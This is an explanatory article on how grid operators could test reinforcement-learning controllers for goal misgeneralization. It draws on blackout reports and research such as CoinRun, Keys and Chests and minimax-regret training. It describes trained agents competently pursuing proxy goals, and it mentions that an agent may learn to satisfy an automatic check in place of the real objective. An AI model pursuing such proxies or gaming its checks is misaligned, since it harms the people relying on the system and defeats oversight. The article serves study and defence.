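# How grid operators could validate learned controllers against pursuing the wrong objective

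## Grid controllers, contingencies and wrong objectives

A transmission operator is the organisation that runs a high-voltage electricity grid in real time and is responsible for its security. Its control-room staff monitor line flows and voltages around the clock and intervene when one nears a limit. They can ask a power station to produce more or less, open and close switches or, if nothing else works, disconnect customers. Some events happen too fast for people to respond, so operators have long handled them with automatic schemes whose rules engineers write out in full.

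Researchers now train grid controllers by trial and error in simulation, and a few operators have started trying them out. A trained controller has no written rules that an engineer could check line by line, so operators need another way to find out what it will do in an outage that never came up in training. It might lack the skill to handle the outage or, more awkwardly, it might competently pursue an objective that matched the operator's in every simulated case but no longer does.

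### Flows, limits and contingencies

Power in an alternating-current grid divides among all the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance (roughly, their opposition to alternating current), so a path with half the impedance carries twice the power. When a line trips, meaning that protective relays disconnect it, its share moves to the remaining paths almost at once, without anyone directing it.

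Every line has a rating, a limit on how much it can carry. Current heats the conductor, which stretches and sags, and if it sags far enough it can arc to a tree. Many lines also have a higher emergency rating for short periods. Past that point, relays may disconnect the line to protect it. Cascades start when this pushes the line's flow onto neighbouring lines, which may already be close to their own limits.

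The standard defence is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the sudden loss of any single line, transformer or generator. Engineers call such a loss a contingency. Every few minutes, control-room computers simulate a list of contingencies on a model of the present grid and flag any that would push it outside those limits. After a real loss, operators must return the grid to a state in which it could survive the next one. In a few places they plan for two simultaneous losses (N-2), for instance where two lines share the same towers.

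The N-1 rule protects only against losses on the operators' contingency list. *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), the final report of an expert panel at ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes a case from the Balkans. At 12:09 a 400 kV line in Montenegro short-circuited to vegetation and tripped. The grid was no longer N-1 secure, but the automatic calculations, which ran every 15 minutes, showed no violation. Neither the Montenegrin nor the Bosnian operator's model extended far enough to simulate the loss of the line between Albania and Greece, and at 12:21 that line tripped too. Overloads of around 120 to 130% then disconnected three more lines within 31.5 seconds, before dispatchers could act. A couple of minutes later the voltage collapsed. Bosnia and Herzegovina lost all of its demand, Albania 97%, Montenegro 72% and Croatia 26%.

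Special protection schemes are useful because a machine can respond within half a minute, which is too short for a control room. A scheme detects a preset condition and responds by fixed logic, all within seconds or less. A typical rule might trip a particular generator if two specified lines are open and the flow on a third exceeds 900 MW. An older definition distinguishes these schemes from ordinary relays. It is reproduced in *Proposed Definition of “Remedial Action Scheme” (RAS)* (2014) by NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for North America. An ordinary relay isolates the component that has failed, while a special protection scheme takes some other corrective action, such as changing generation, demand or the configuration of the grid, to keep the rest of the system stable. The definition excludes simple load shedding triggered by low frequency or low voltage, and gives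 "remedial action scheme" as another name for special protection schemes.

The logic is fixed and short, so a reviewer can read it and check what it would do in each event it was built for. North America's approval standard relies on this kind of review.

### How a controller learns from a simulator

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a score, and a training program searches for a rule that scores well. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for this kind of work, built with staff of the French, German and British grid operators RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO. It gives concrete examples of the score, the training program and the rule.

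The state is what the controller observes at each step: the output of each generator, the demand at each load, and the status and capacity of each line. An action is something the controller can do in response. In *RL2Grid*, some actions change the topology, meaning how lines and other equipment connect at the substations. These cost almost nothing because they only involve remote switching, but in the larger test grids a single substation can have over 65,000 possible configurations. Other actions, called redispatch, change what power stations produce, and the operator has to pay for the disruption. The reward is a number the controller receives after each step. The policy is the trained part, which *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) defines as a mapping that selects actions based on the state. It is usually a neural network, whose numerical weights mean little to a reader.

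All of this happens inside a simulator, a program that computes how the grid would respond. In *RL2Grid* an episode covers a month of operation in five-minute steps. The training program runs many steps and adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Some of the benchmark's grids include an "opponent", a routine that disconnects a random line without warning, so that training also includes contingencies. Training covers only the kinds of outage that the simulator produces.

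The reward is the only place where the engineers state what they want. Marchesini and colleagues use a weighted sum of three parts. The first rewards each step that the grid survives, the second rewards spare capacity on lines and penalises overloads and disconnections, and the third penalises redispatch and energy losses. Other researchers use a simpler proxy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2023) stresses that a reward should penalise overloaded lines, and uses energy efficiency, the ratio of demand served to power generated, for this purpose. Heavily loaded grids tend to be inefficient because losses rise steeply with current, but one short line can be badly overloaded while the grid as a whole wastes very little power.

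### Two paths and 1,500 megawatts

In this invented example, two paths carry 1,500 MW from a region with surplus generation to a city. The main path, called the corridor, is rated at 1,000 MW. The parallel path has two circuits and is rated at 600 MW. The ratio of the corridor's impedance to the parallel path's is 4 to 11, so the corridor carries 1,100 MW, which is 100 MW over its rating, and the parallel path carries 400 MW.

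A learned controller operates a phase-shifting transformer, a device that changes the voltage angle on a path to move power from one path to the other. The controller can also cut the transfer through redispatch, which costs money and involves lowering generation in the exporting region and raising it near the city. Here it uses the transformer to change the split to 950/550, which brings both paths within their ratings without the cost of redispatch.

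Then one circuit of the parallel path trips, which cuts the path's rating to 300 MW and raises its impedance to 20 on the same scale. If we assume for simplicity that the transformer is at its neutral setting, the corridor now carries 1,250 MW and the parallel path 250 MW. The corridor can carry this much for only a few minutes, so the controller has that long to respond.

Suppose the controller learned in training to "keep the corridor below 1,000 MW". It does what has always worked and pushes the split back to 950/550, which keeps the corridor within its limit. But the surviving circuit next to it now carries 550 MW, 183% of its 300 MW rating. That is far worse than the overloads that tripped lines within seconds in the Balkans. If that circuit trips as well, all 1,500 MW shifts to a corridor built for 1,000 MW.

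The operator's intended objective was to keep every path within whatever its rating is at the time. No setting of the transformer can achieve that now, because the two ratings add up to only 1,300 MW. The right response is to cut the transfer to 1,200 MW, which splits 1,000/200. (A cut to 1,300 MW, with some help from the transformer, would load both paths to exactly their limits. The operator in this example prefers to keep some room on the weakened path.)

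| Situation | Transfer (MW) | Corridor: flow / rating | Parallel path: flow / rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All circuits in service, no adjustment | 1,500 | 1,100 / 1,000 | 400 / 600 |
| Transformer shifts 150 MW | 1,500 | 950 / 1,000 | 550 / 600 |
| One parallel circuit lost | 1,500 | 1,250 / 1,000 | 250 / 300 |
| Response that protects only the corridor | 1,500 | 950 / 1,000 | 550 / 300 |
| Response the operator intended | 1,200 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 200 / 300 |

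### Three failures that need different repairs

An overload after that outage can have several causes, and an operator who confuses them will try to fix the wrong thing.

The fault may lie in the reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what its designer prefers. Here an engineer might have written a penalty for the corridor and forgotten the parallel path, so 950/550 would get the full reward even with a circuit out. A subtler mistake would be to reward the total spare capacity on the two paths. After the outage that total is 1,300 minus 1,500, or −200 MW, however the power divides, so the reward is the same for 1,250/250 and 950/550 and doesn't discourage the second. People can at least inspect a misspecified reward. They can compute the reward for each response in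 the outage state, see that the wrong response does well, and fix the problem by rewriting the reward.

Even with a correct reward, the controller may be incompetent in the new state because it has never received these readings before. It might move the transformer back and forth, or cut 40 MW and stop, leaving the corridor overloaded until a relay trips it. This is a capability failure because the controller's actions serve no objective well. The natural remedy is more training or a better model of the grid.

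The table shows a case of goal misgeneralization. The reward was correct and would have penalised 550 MW on a 300 MW path if that situation had come up. The policy is also competent, since it brings the corridor to 950 MW as precisely as before. But its learned behaviour serves a proxy objective, which calls for the same actions as the intended objective in training and different ones elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including an agent in the video game CoinRun that was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the right.

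Langosco and colleagues give a testable meaning to the claim that a policy "pursues" an objective, without assuming that it has wishes. They compare how probable the recorded behaviour would be if it came from optimising some reward with how probable it would be if it came from an arbitrary policy that optimises nothing. If the behaviour is more probable under the first explanation but scores low on the true reward, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In the example, an engineer could rerun the outage with transfers of 1,400 and 1,450 MW. If the flow on the corridor ends up just under 1,000 MW every time, the result is unlikely to be bad luck.

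Langosco and colleagues also name two conditions that are necessary for the failure but don't guarantee it. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work when conditions change, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet on a grid. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be simpler than the intended objective. For example, "keep the corridor below 1,000 MW" depends on one flow and one constant, while the intended objective depends on every flow and on ratings that change when equipment fails.

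Of the three problems, this one is helped least by the usual remedy of improving the model. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans ahead with a learned model of its surroundings and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a better model makes the policy more effective at reaching the wrong goal. A controller with a more accurate power-flow model would reach 950/550 faster and more precisely. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent agent that causes accidents, because it can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

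### Why training scores cannot separate the two objectives

In the earlier state with all circuits in service, "keep the corridor below 1,000 MW" and "keep every path within its rating" both lead to 950/550. If every training episode is like this, policies that follow either objective will take the same actions and earn the same rewards, so more training of that kind cannot distinguish them.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such situations never produces a signal against the proxy. In a distinguishing situation, some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal, so training there can discourage pursuit of the proxy.

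Their first theorem shows why a few distinguishing episodes may not be enough. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that a fraction $\alpha$ of training situations are distinguishing, and that training stops once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop with this policy. For example, if the circuit outage appears in one episode in a thousand, a controller that scores 0 in those episodes and 1 in the rest averages 0.999. Few training runs get close enough to the optimum to rule out such a controller.

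The damage comes when conditions change. If the distinguishing situations make up a fraction $\beta$ of real operation and the proxy's loss exceeds $C$ in each, the average loss exceeds $\beta C$. During a long repair that keeps one circuit out half the time, with $C = 0.4$, the average loss is more than a fifth of the whole scale, even though the controller's training record was nearly perfect. The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, not how often training will produce one. That depends on the network and the training method, and nobody seems to have a good estimate for grid controllers.

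Grid research offers a hint that scores also distinguish poorly between agents in practice. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes its own experiments, compares agents trained by one algorithm on several different reward functions. The agents survived for nearly the same number of time steps, and the choice of reward had minimal effect on their final performance. Survival time doesn't show whether the agents had all learned much the same behaviour, which would make the result harmless, or had learned different behaviours that the test grid gave them no occasion to show.

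An engineer can tell the objectives apart with a distinguishing test, a state in which the intended objective and a suspected proxy call for different actions. In the two-path example, the test takes one simulated run with a parallel circuit out of service. But somebody has to suspect the proxy first, or at least think of removing that circuit. And a controller that produces a 950/550 split may have learned to protect the corridor or only to restore a familiar split. To find out which, the engineer needs another test, such as one with a smaller transfer, where protecting the corridor no longer requires a 950/550 split.

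## Experiments in which trained agents pursued the wrong goal

Most of the evidence on goal misgeneralization comes from video games and mazes, because researchers can move the goal and see where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that agents can't rely on memorised layouts. They then trained neural networks to play the games from the pixels on the screen.

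### The coin, the corner and the keys

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

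The agent might have learned to run to the wall rather than to the right, since both proxies fit this behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through.

The training method also uses a critic, which estimates future reward to guide the policy's learning. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to it. So the policy and the critic had learned different proxies. An engineer who tried to infer a controller's objective from its value estimates could easily get it wrong.

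In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. In a variant where the goal had no fixed position, the agent learned to find a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It's hard to call that a mistake, since the training didn't distinguish between colour and shape as the goal.

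Keys and Chests is closer to what might happen on a grid, because the proxy, collecting keys, is useful. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were nearly always worth having. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. A controller trained on a grid with scarce reserves could similarly learn to hoard them.

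*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes more cases in which agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, it learned to follow an expert that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that used a wrong order, the agent followed it despite receiving negative rewards. Another agent learned to collect shields in a world full of monsters and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone.

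Researchers built most of these examples on purpose, by choosing training conditions that left the goal ambiguous. The examples prove that the failure can happen with a correct reward, but operators can't use them to estimate how often it happens in ordinary engineering projects.

### How much variety is enough

The obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. When Langosco and colleagues randomised it in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test. Randomising it in more levels helped more.

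But 2% isn't enough in every environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They first used ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix. When the cheese was usually in a corner, the agent needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal, and it needed about the same in their version of Keys and Chests. When the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy was finding the dish, 1% was enough. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish world. An outage that occurs in one in a thousand simulated episodes is too rare to meet any of these thresholds.

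An engineer can make a rare outage more common in the simulator only after someone has identified it as important. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore looked for a training method that would find such situations automatically.

### Training against the worst case

Their method depends on regret, the gap between the score a policy gets in a situation and the best score any policy could get there. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ in situation $\theta$, the regret is

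$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of situations. Minimax-regret training aims to minimise regret, the gap between the best possible score and the policy's score, when an adversary picks the situations that make this gap largest. A controller that scores 0 in one rare outage and 1 everywhere else might average 0.999, which is excellent by the standard of ordinary training. But if a score of 1 was possible in that outage, an adversary that always picks it raises the controller's regret to 1.

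The adversary maximises regret because an adversary that looked for low scores would keep returning to outages that end badly whatever the controller does. Regret in those outages is zero, since no policy could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the worst score can still produce the wrong goal when such situations exist.

They prove in their second theorem that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on the true goal in deployment, whatever the mix of situations there. A policy that can observe which situation it is in could in principle act optimally in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix the adversary can choose, and so on every other mix. Unlike in ordinary training, this holds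 however rare the distinguishing situations were at the start.

The guarantee has conditions, some of which are hard to meet on a grid. The training space must contain the situations that will occur in deployment. In the Balkan blackout, the line between Albania and Greece lay outside two operators' models, so no adversary working with those models could have tripped it. The reward must also be correct in rare situations, which engineers are least likely to have thought about when they wrote it. The adversary must find the worst case, and if it only comes close, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. The guarantee is also looser for a controller that can't observe the full situation.

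In practice, an adversary can only approximate the choice of levels where the agent's regret is highest. One method in the experiments samples levels from the ordinary mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept. With the cheese usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training did not. ACCEL did best when Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it the exact best score for each level, which they computed with a graph algorithm. It then learned the right goal in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

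Without that help, the results were less consistent. The methods then estimated the best possible score in a level as the highest score the agent had achieved there. In Keys and Chests, an agent seldom scores well by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low, the regret looked small and the adversary skipped the levels it should have chosen. As a result, ACCEL did worse than ordinary random training. The methods also struggled when the distinguishing levels were very rare. If the mix contained none, there was nothing to replay, and ACCEL could succeed only if its edits created them.

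Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They find that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels, especially as environments grow. Their own measure did better, particularly in large environments, but they aimed to improve generalisation broadly rather than to address the choice between a goal and its proxy. Grid engineers may have an advantage because optimisation software can compute a good response to many simulated outages, which would give the adversary a close estimate of the best achievable score.

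### Whether a small policy can have a goal

A sceptic might say that these networks only use a few million weights to turn screen patterns into button presses, and that researchers attribute goals to them afterwards.

The definition used by Langosco and colleagues survives this objection because it concerns only behaviour. It counts low-scoring behaviour as misgeneralized if an optimiser explains it better than a policy that optimises nothing. The comparison uses two sums over explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of states and actions in an episode:

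$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand sum is over possible rewards $R$, and the right-hand sum is over possible "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each reward or device.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted movements in a 20-by-20 grid, where they could do the calculations. A lower number in the middle columns means a more probable trajectory.

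| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition requires a list of candidate goals and a list of devices, but not a description of the goal inside the network. In this test, a device could react only to the type of cell directly in front of it. A different list would change the numbers and perhaps the verdict. Langosco and colleagues concede that sensible prior weights are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so they are unlikely to be computable for a national grid.

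*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), proposes a measure that is easier to apply. Researchers test an agent's relevant skills separately and estimate the score it could reach by using them fully. They then place its actual score on a scale from 0, for random behaviour, to 1, for full use of those skills. An operator could make a similar comparison to distinguish incompetence from a wrong objective. If a controller can unload a certain line when that is its whole task but leaves the line overloaded during an outage, lack of skill is probably not the reason.

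Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that any measure of goal-directedness only captures how well a formal model fits a system, and can't reveal an objective property. A mouse that runs to some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. Any description of its goal can be made more specific, and no general method picks the right level of detail. They also imagine a mouse in a grid where every move leads into the same black hole, so random steps and optimal steps look identical.

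Rajcic and Søgaard seem to be right about this, but an operator can accept it, because an operator needs to distinguish two descriptions of a controller's objective only if they lead to different actions in a grid state that could occur. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing systems in realistic simulations instead of searching for hidden goals, which suits an industry that already relies on simulation.

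But the objection also implies that a few tests won't settle how a policy behaves if it has no single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco's maze networks, which had trained with cheese in a small region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, the network went to the cheese 71.4% of the time and to the corner in other cases. A seriously flawed policy that behaved correctly at that rate would pass three randomly chosen tests that distinguish the two goals more than a third of the time.

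However, Mini and colleagues could predict the choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided. A grid engineer could similarly map the conditions under which a controller's behaviour switches, which takes many runs but no theory of what a goal is.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

Mini and colleagues also inspected the 128 small maps of the maze, called channels, that the network computes halfway through. By eye, they found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced those channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 values at that layer was often enough to send the agent to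 a location the researchers chose.

This result is impressive, but the method is far from able to certify a controller. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so the network had other parts that steered the agent toward the cheese, which the researchers hadn't found. The network also often ignored the cheese, so an engineer who found part of a controller that tracks a line's loading couldn't conclude that the controller would act on that loading.

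Rajcic and Søgaard tried a cruder approach. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Mini and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and it is easy to recognise in a maze. A threshold on a power flow might be much harder to spot.

Some researchers avoid the problem by training policies that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a decision-tree policy that learned to cross a small world where the goal and the lava never moved. A reader can see that the tree's rules solve that one layout and are not a general rule for reaching the goal. Trees become unwieldy on harder tasks, so *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) keeps neural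 networks for low-level skills and lets a readable policy choose among them. The resulting agents followed the goals in the games' manuals better than ordinary agents did. On a grid, this design would let a reviewer read when the controller decides to relieve a line, but the switching would stay opaque.

People can easily overrate an explanation that looks clear. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a sensible way to test explanations in explainable reinforcement learning. Researchers train agents on different known goals, show people an explanation of one agent's decision, and ask them which goal that agent was pursuing.

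Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict the goal from the training history instead. They trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, in many cases followed by a second object, and then let them choose between the objects in 276 pairs. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of Langosco's result with the gem. A model with 57 fitted numbers could predict the preferences of 298 agents from their training alone, though not perfectly.

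Brown and Young also found that agents kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features no longer related to the reward. This matters to grid operators, who will want to retrain a controller whenever the grid changes, because retraining on a corrected set of outages might leave an old proxy in place. The experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm and only mazes, with a single run per agent. They don't yet establish a general rule, but they are a reason to repeat the old tests after retraining.

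### What a held-out test set can miss

Developers usually test a trained model on data held back from training. In CoinRun, this would mean thousands of new levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and the agent would do well on them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that an agent can learn the wrong goal when its training data fit both that goal and the right one. It adds that an agent rewarded by an automatic check may learn to satisfy the check itself, even if the check was right every time in training. In the Balkan blackout, a controller that had learned to keep the automatic calculations free of violations would have had no reason to act after the first line tripped, because the calculations showed none.

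A larger held-out set doesn't help much. Suppose an outage that would distinguish the wrong objective from the intended one occurs in one simulated episode in 10,000, and engineers hold back 5,000 episodes. The held-out set has a 61% chance of containing no such outage. If the outage appears once and the controller fails completely, the average score drops by only 0.0002.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learned to use a web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The factual questions in training came with a particular formatting cue. When a mathematics question carried the same cue, the agent searched the web. The paper groups test cases by the correct answer and the misleading cue, then compares the worst group's error with the average. Engineers could similarly score a grid controller on each type of outage separately instead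 of averaging across them.

When testing an agent, the choice of variations matters more than their number. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid to a goal. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated the grid, reflected it or swapped the start with the goal. They then removed the door from a task in which a key had opened it, and the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Where two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time, a tendency that testing on more rotated grids would not have revealed.

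Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal exactly if the agent is a perfect optimiser, it sees everything and the experimenter can freely design its surroundings. For cases outside those conditions, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, even assuming that the agent uses a model of the world to guide its actions.

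A regret-seeking adversary can find some states that distinguish the intended objective from a proxy without anyone having to identify the proxy first, as long as the simulator can produce those states. To find others, engineers can start by listing whatever never changed in training. In CoinRun, that list would have included the coin's position, which was the same in all 100,000 levels. On a grid, it might include a line that was never out for maintenance, a rating that stayed the same all year or a transfer that always flowed from north to south. Engineers can then change each of these in the simulator, first alone and then in combination with an outage.

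## Two protection schemes that worked as designed in the 2011 Southwest blackout

Automatic schemes that engineers write by hand can also go wrong when grid conditions differ from those they were built for. On 8 September 2011, two such special protection schemes in southern California acted according to their settings and helped to black out about 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and the Mexican state of Baja California. One of them, the S Line scheme, failed in much the way a controller with a proxy objective would, and its rule is short enough that readers can see exactly where it went wrong.

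### Eleven minutes

Power reached San Diego that afternoon by three parallel routes. A 500 kV line came from Arizona in the east. Five 230 kV lines, known together as Path 44, came from the north by way of the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third route was a lower-voltage network between them, much of it owned by the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility in the inland desert valleys.

At 15:27:39 the Arizona line tripped after a technician skipped a step while isolating equipment at a substation. The line was carrying about 1,400 MW, 78% of its limit, and under the N-1 rule the grid should have survived its loss. According to *Sequence of Events* (2012), a fact sheet from FERC, the US federal energy regulator, the flow on Path 44 rose by 84%, and 12% of the lost line's flow moved onto IID's 92 kV network. The load on two Coachella Valley transformers feeding this network jumped to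 130% of their normal rating. Their relays were set to trip at 127% and disconnected both transformers within 40 seconds. IID's contingency analysis had shown 44 minutes earlier that losing one of them would overload the other past its trip point, but the operator on duty wasn't watching that display.

Over the next nine minutes more transformers, lines and generators tripped, and the load on Path 44 gradually increased. At 15:37:55 another line tripped, leaving the S Line, a 230 kV connection from the San Diego side, as the only supply to the southern part of IID's network. The current on Path 44 rose to 8,400 amps. Three seconds later the S Line scheme tripped several generators, which pushed the current on Path 44 to 9,500 amps, and about four seconds after that it opened the S Line. At 15:38:21 the San Onofre scheme, which responds to a sustained current above 8,000 amps, cut San Diego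 off from the north. San Diego, Baja California and the area around Yuma, Arizona, formed an island with far too little generation, and the whole island lost power 17 seconds later.

In a joint investigation, the regulator and NERC put most of the blame on poor planning and on control room operators' limited view of neighbouring grids. The two protection schemes were only part of the cause, but they are the part that is relevant to learned controllers.

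### The S Line scheme

The S Line runs from the Imperial Valley substation, which IID shares with San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), to IID's El Centro substation. Transformers there step the power down from 230 kV to 161 kV and 92 kV for IID's own network. The scheme measured the flow towards El Centro. Above 269 MW, it tripped generators at La Rosita in Mexico that supplied the Imperial Valley substation. Above 289 MW, it disconnected the line.

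There were originally two reasons for this. The first was that new power stations connecting at Imperial Valley threatened to overload the only 230/161 kV transformer El Centro had when the scheme went into service. Everything the S Line delivered had to pass through that transformer, so the flow on the line was then about as good a guide to the transformer's loading as a meter on the transformer itself. The second was that a double outage (N-2) at Miguel, an SDG&E substation, could have overloaded IID's network.

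Neither reason still applied by 2011. IID had added a 230/92 kV transformer at El Centro, which gave power a second way into the lower-voltage network and removed the concern about the 230/161 kV transformer. Changes to the equipment and protection at Miguel had dealt with the double outage. But the scheme stayed in service, and IID now relied on it to protect a 161/92 kV transformer at El Centro instead. That transformer also had its own overload relay, which would trip at 178% of the transformer's normal rating.

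When the scheme acted on 8 September, the 161/92 kV transformer it was meant to protect was loaded to 38% of its normal rating. The transformer could have carried more than four times as much power before its own relay tripped. The scheme still disconnected 432 MW of generation because the flow on the S Line had passed 269 MW.

Tripping the generators also failed to bring the flow back under the limit, probably because IID's southern customers had no other supply left, so the S Line had to carry whatever power they drew, no matter which power station produced it. San Diego had been relying on the same generators and replaced their output with imports over Path 44, its only remaining major route.

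The investigators used simulation to work out what would have happened if the scheme had done less.

| What the S Line scheme does | Current on Path 44 afterwards | Does the San Onofre scheme operate? |
|---|---|---|
| Trips the generators, then the line (the actual event) | About 8,700 amps | Yes |
| Trips only the line | About 7,730 amps | No |
| Trips only the generators | Above 8,000 amps | Yes |
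| Does nothing | Above 8,000 amps | Yes |

If the scheme had only opened the line, IID would still have collapsed, but San Diego would probably have kept its power. In the actual event, opening the line took about 800 amps off Path 44, which no longer had to supply IID, but tripping the generators had just added 1,100. Switching the whole scheme off would not have saved San Diego, so the scheme was not simply harmful. Reviewers who asked only whether it should exist would have missed that tripping the generators was the problem.

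The scheme was not due for any review because WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, classed it as local protection and did not periodically reassess schemes in that class. IID had chosen the settings without studying how they would work with its own protection systems, and SDG&E had checked them only against its own protection systems.

### The San Onofre scheme

The San Onofre scheme's only function was to open all five lines at the San Onofre switchyard if the total current on Path 44 stayed above 8,000 amps, equivalent to about 3,100 MW. This would cut off San Diego's supply from the north but keep the plant's two reactors connected to the grid on the Los Angeles side.

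Southern California Edison, which owned the scheme, classed it as a "safety net", WECC's term for protection against rare and extreme events outside normal planning. Edison took the label to mean that it did not have to study the scheme's effect on the wider grid, and it never submitted the scheme for review. WECC's guideline called for a review of any safety net whose unintended operation would cause cascading outages, but finding out whether that applied to San Onofre required the study that Edison believed it did not have to do.

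The scheme had never operated before that day, and no control room was monitoring the 8,000-amp limit. Operators at the California Independent System Operator, which ran most of the state's transmission grid, could see that Path 44 was above its 2,500 MW rating. They believed they had 30 minutes to correct this, so they called on generators that needed 10 or 20 minutes to start. SDG&E later estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers within two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to.

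The separation didn't keep the reactors running either. About six seconds after the lines opened, the turbine controls detected a sudden acceleration and shut down both units. Edison had not checked the scheme against those controls. The shutdown happened to help the rest of the western grid, which had too much generation after losing about 3,400 MW of demand.

The San Onofre scheme was meant to limit the damage from an extreme event, but it caused most of the damage in this one. In the investigators' simulation without the scheme, San Diego and Baja California kept their power, with acceptable voltages in San Diego and minor overloads near the plant. The investigators' findings are inconsistent on whether Yuma would also have kept its power.

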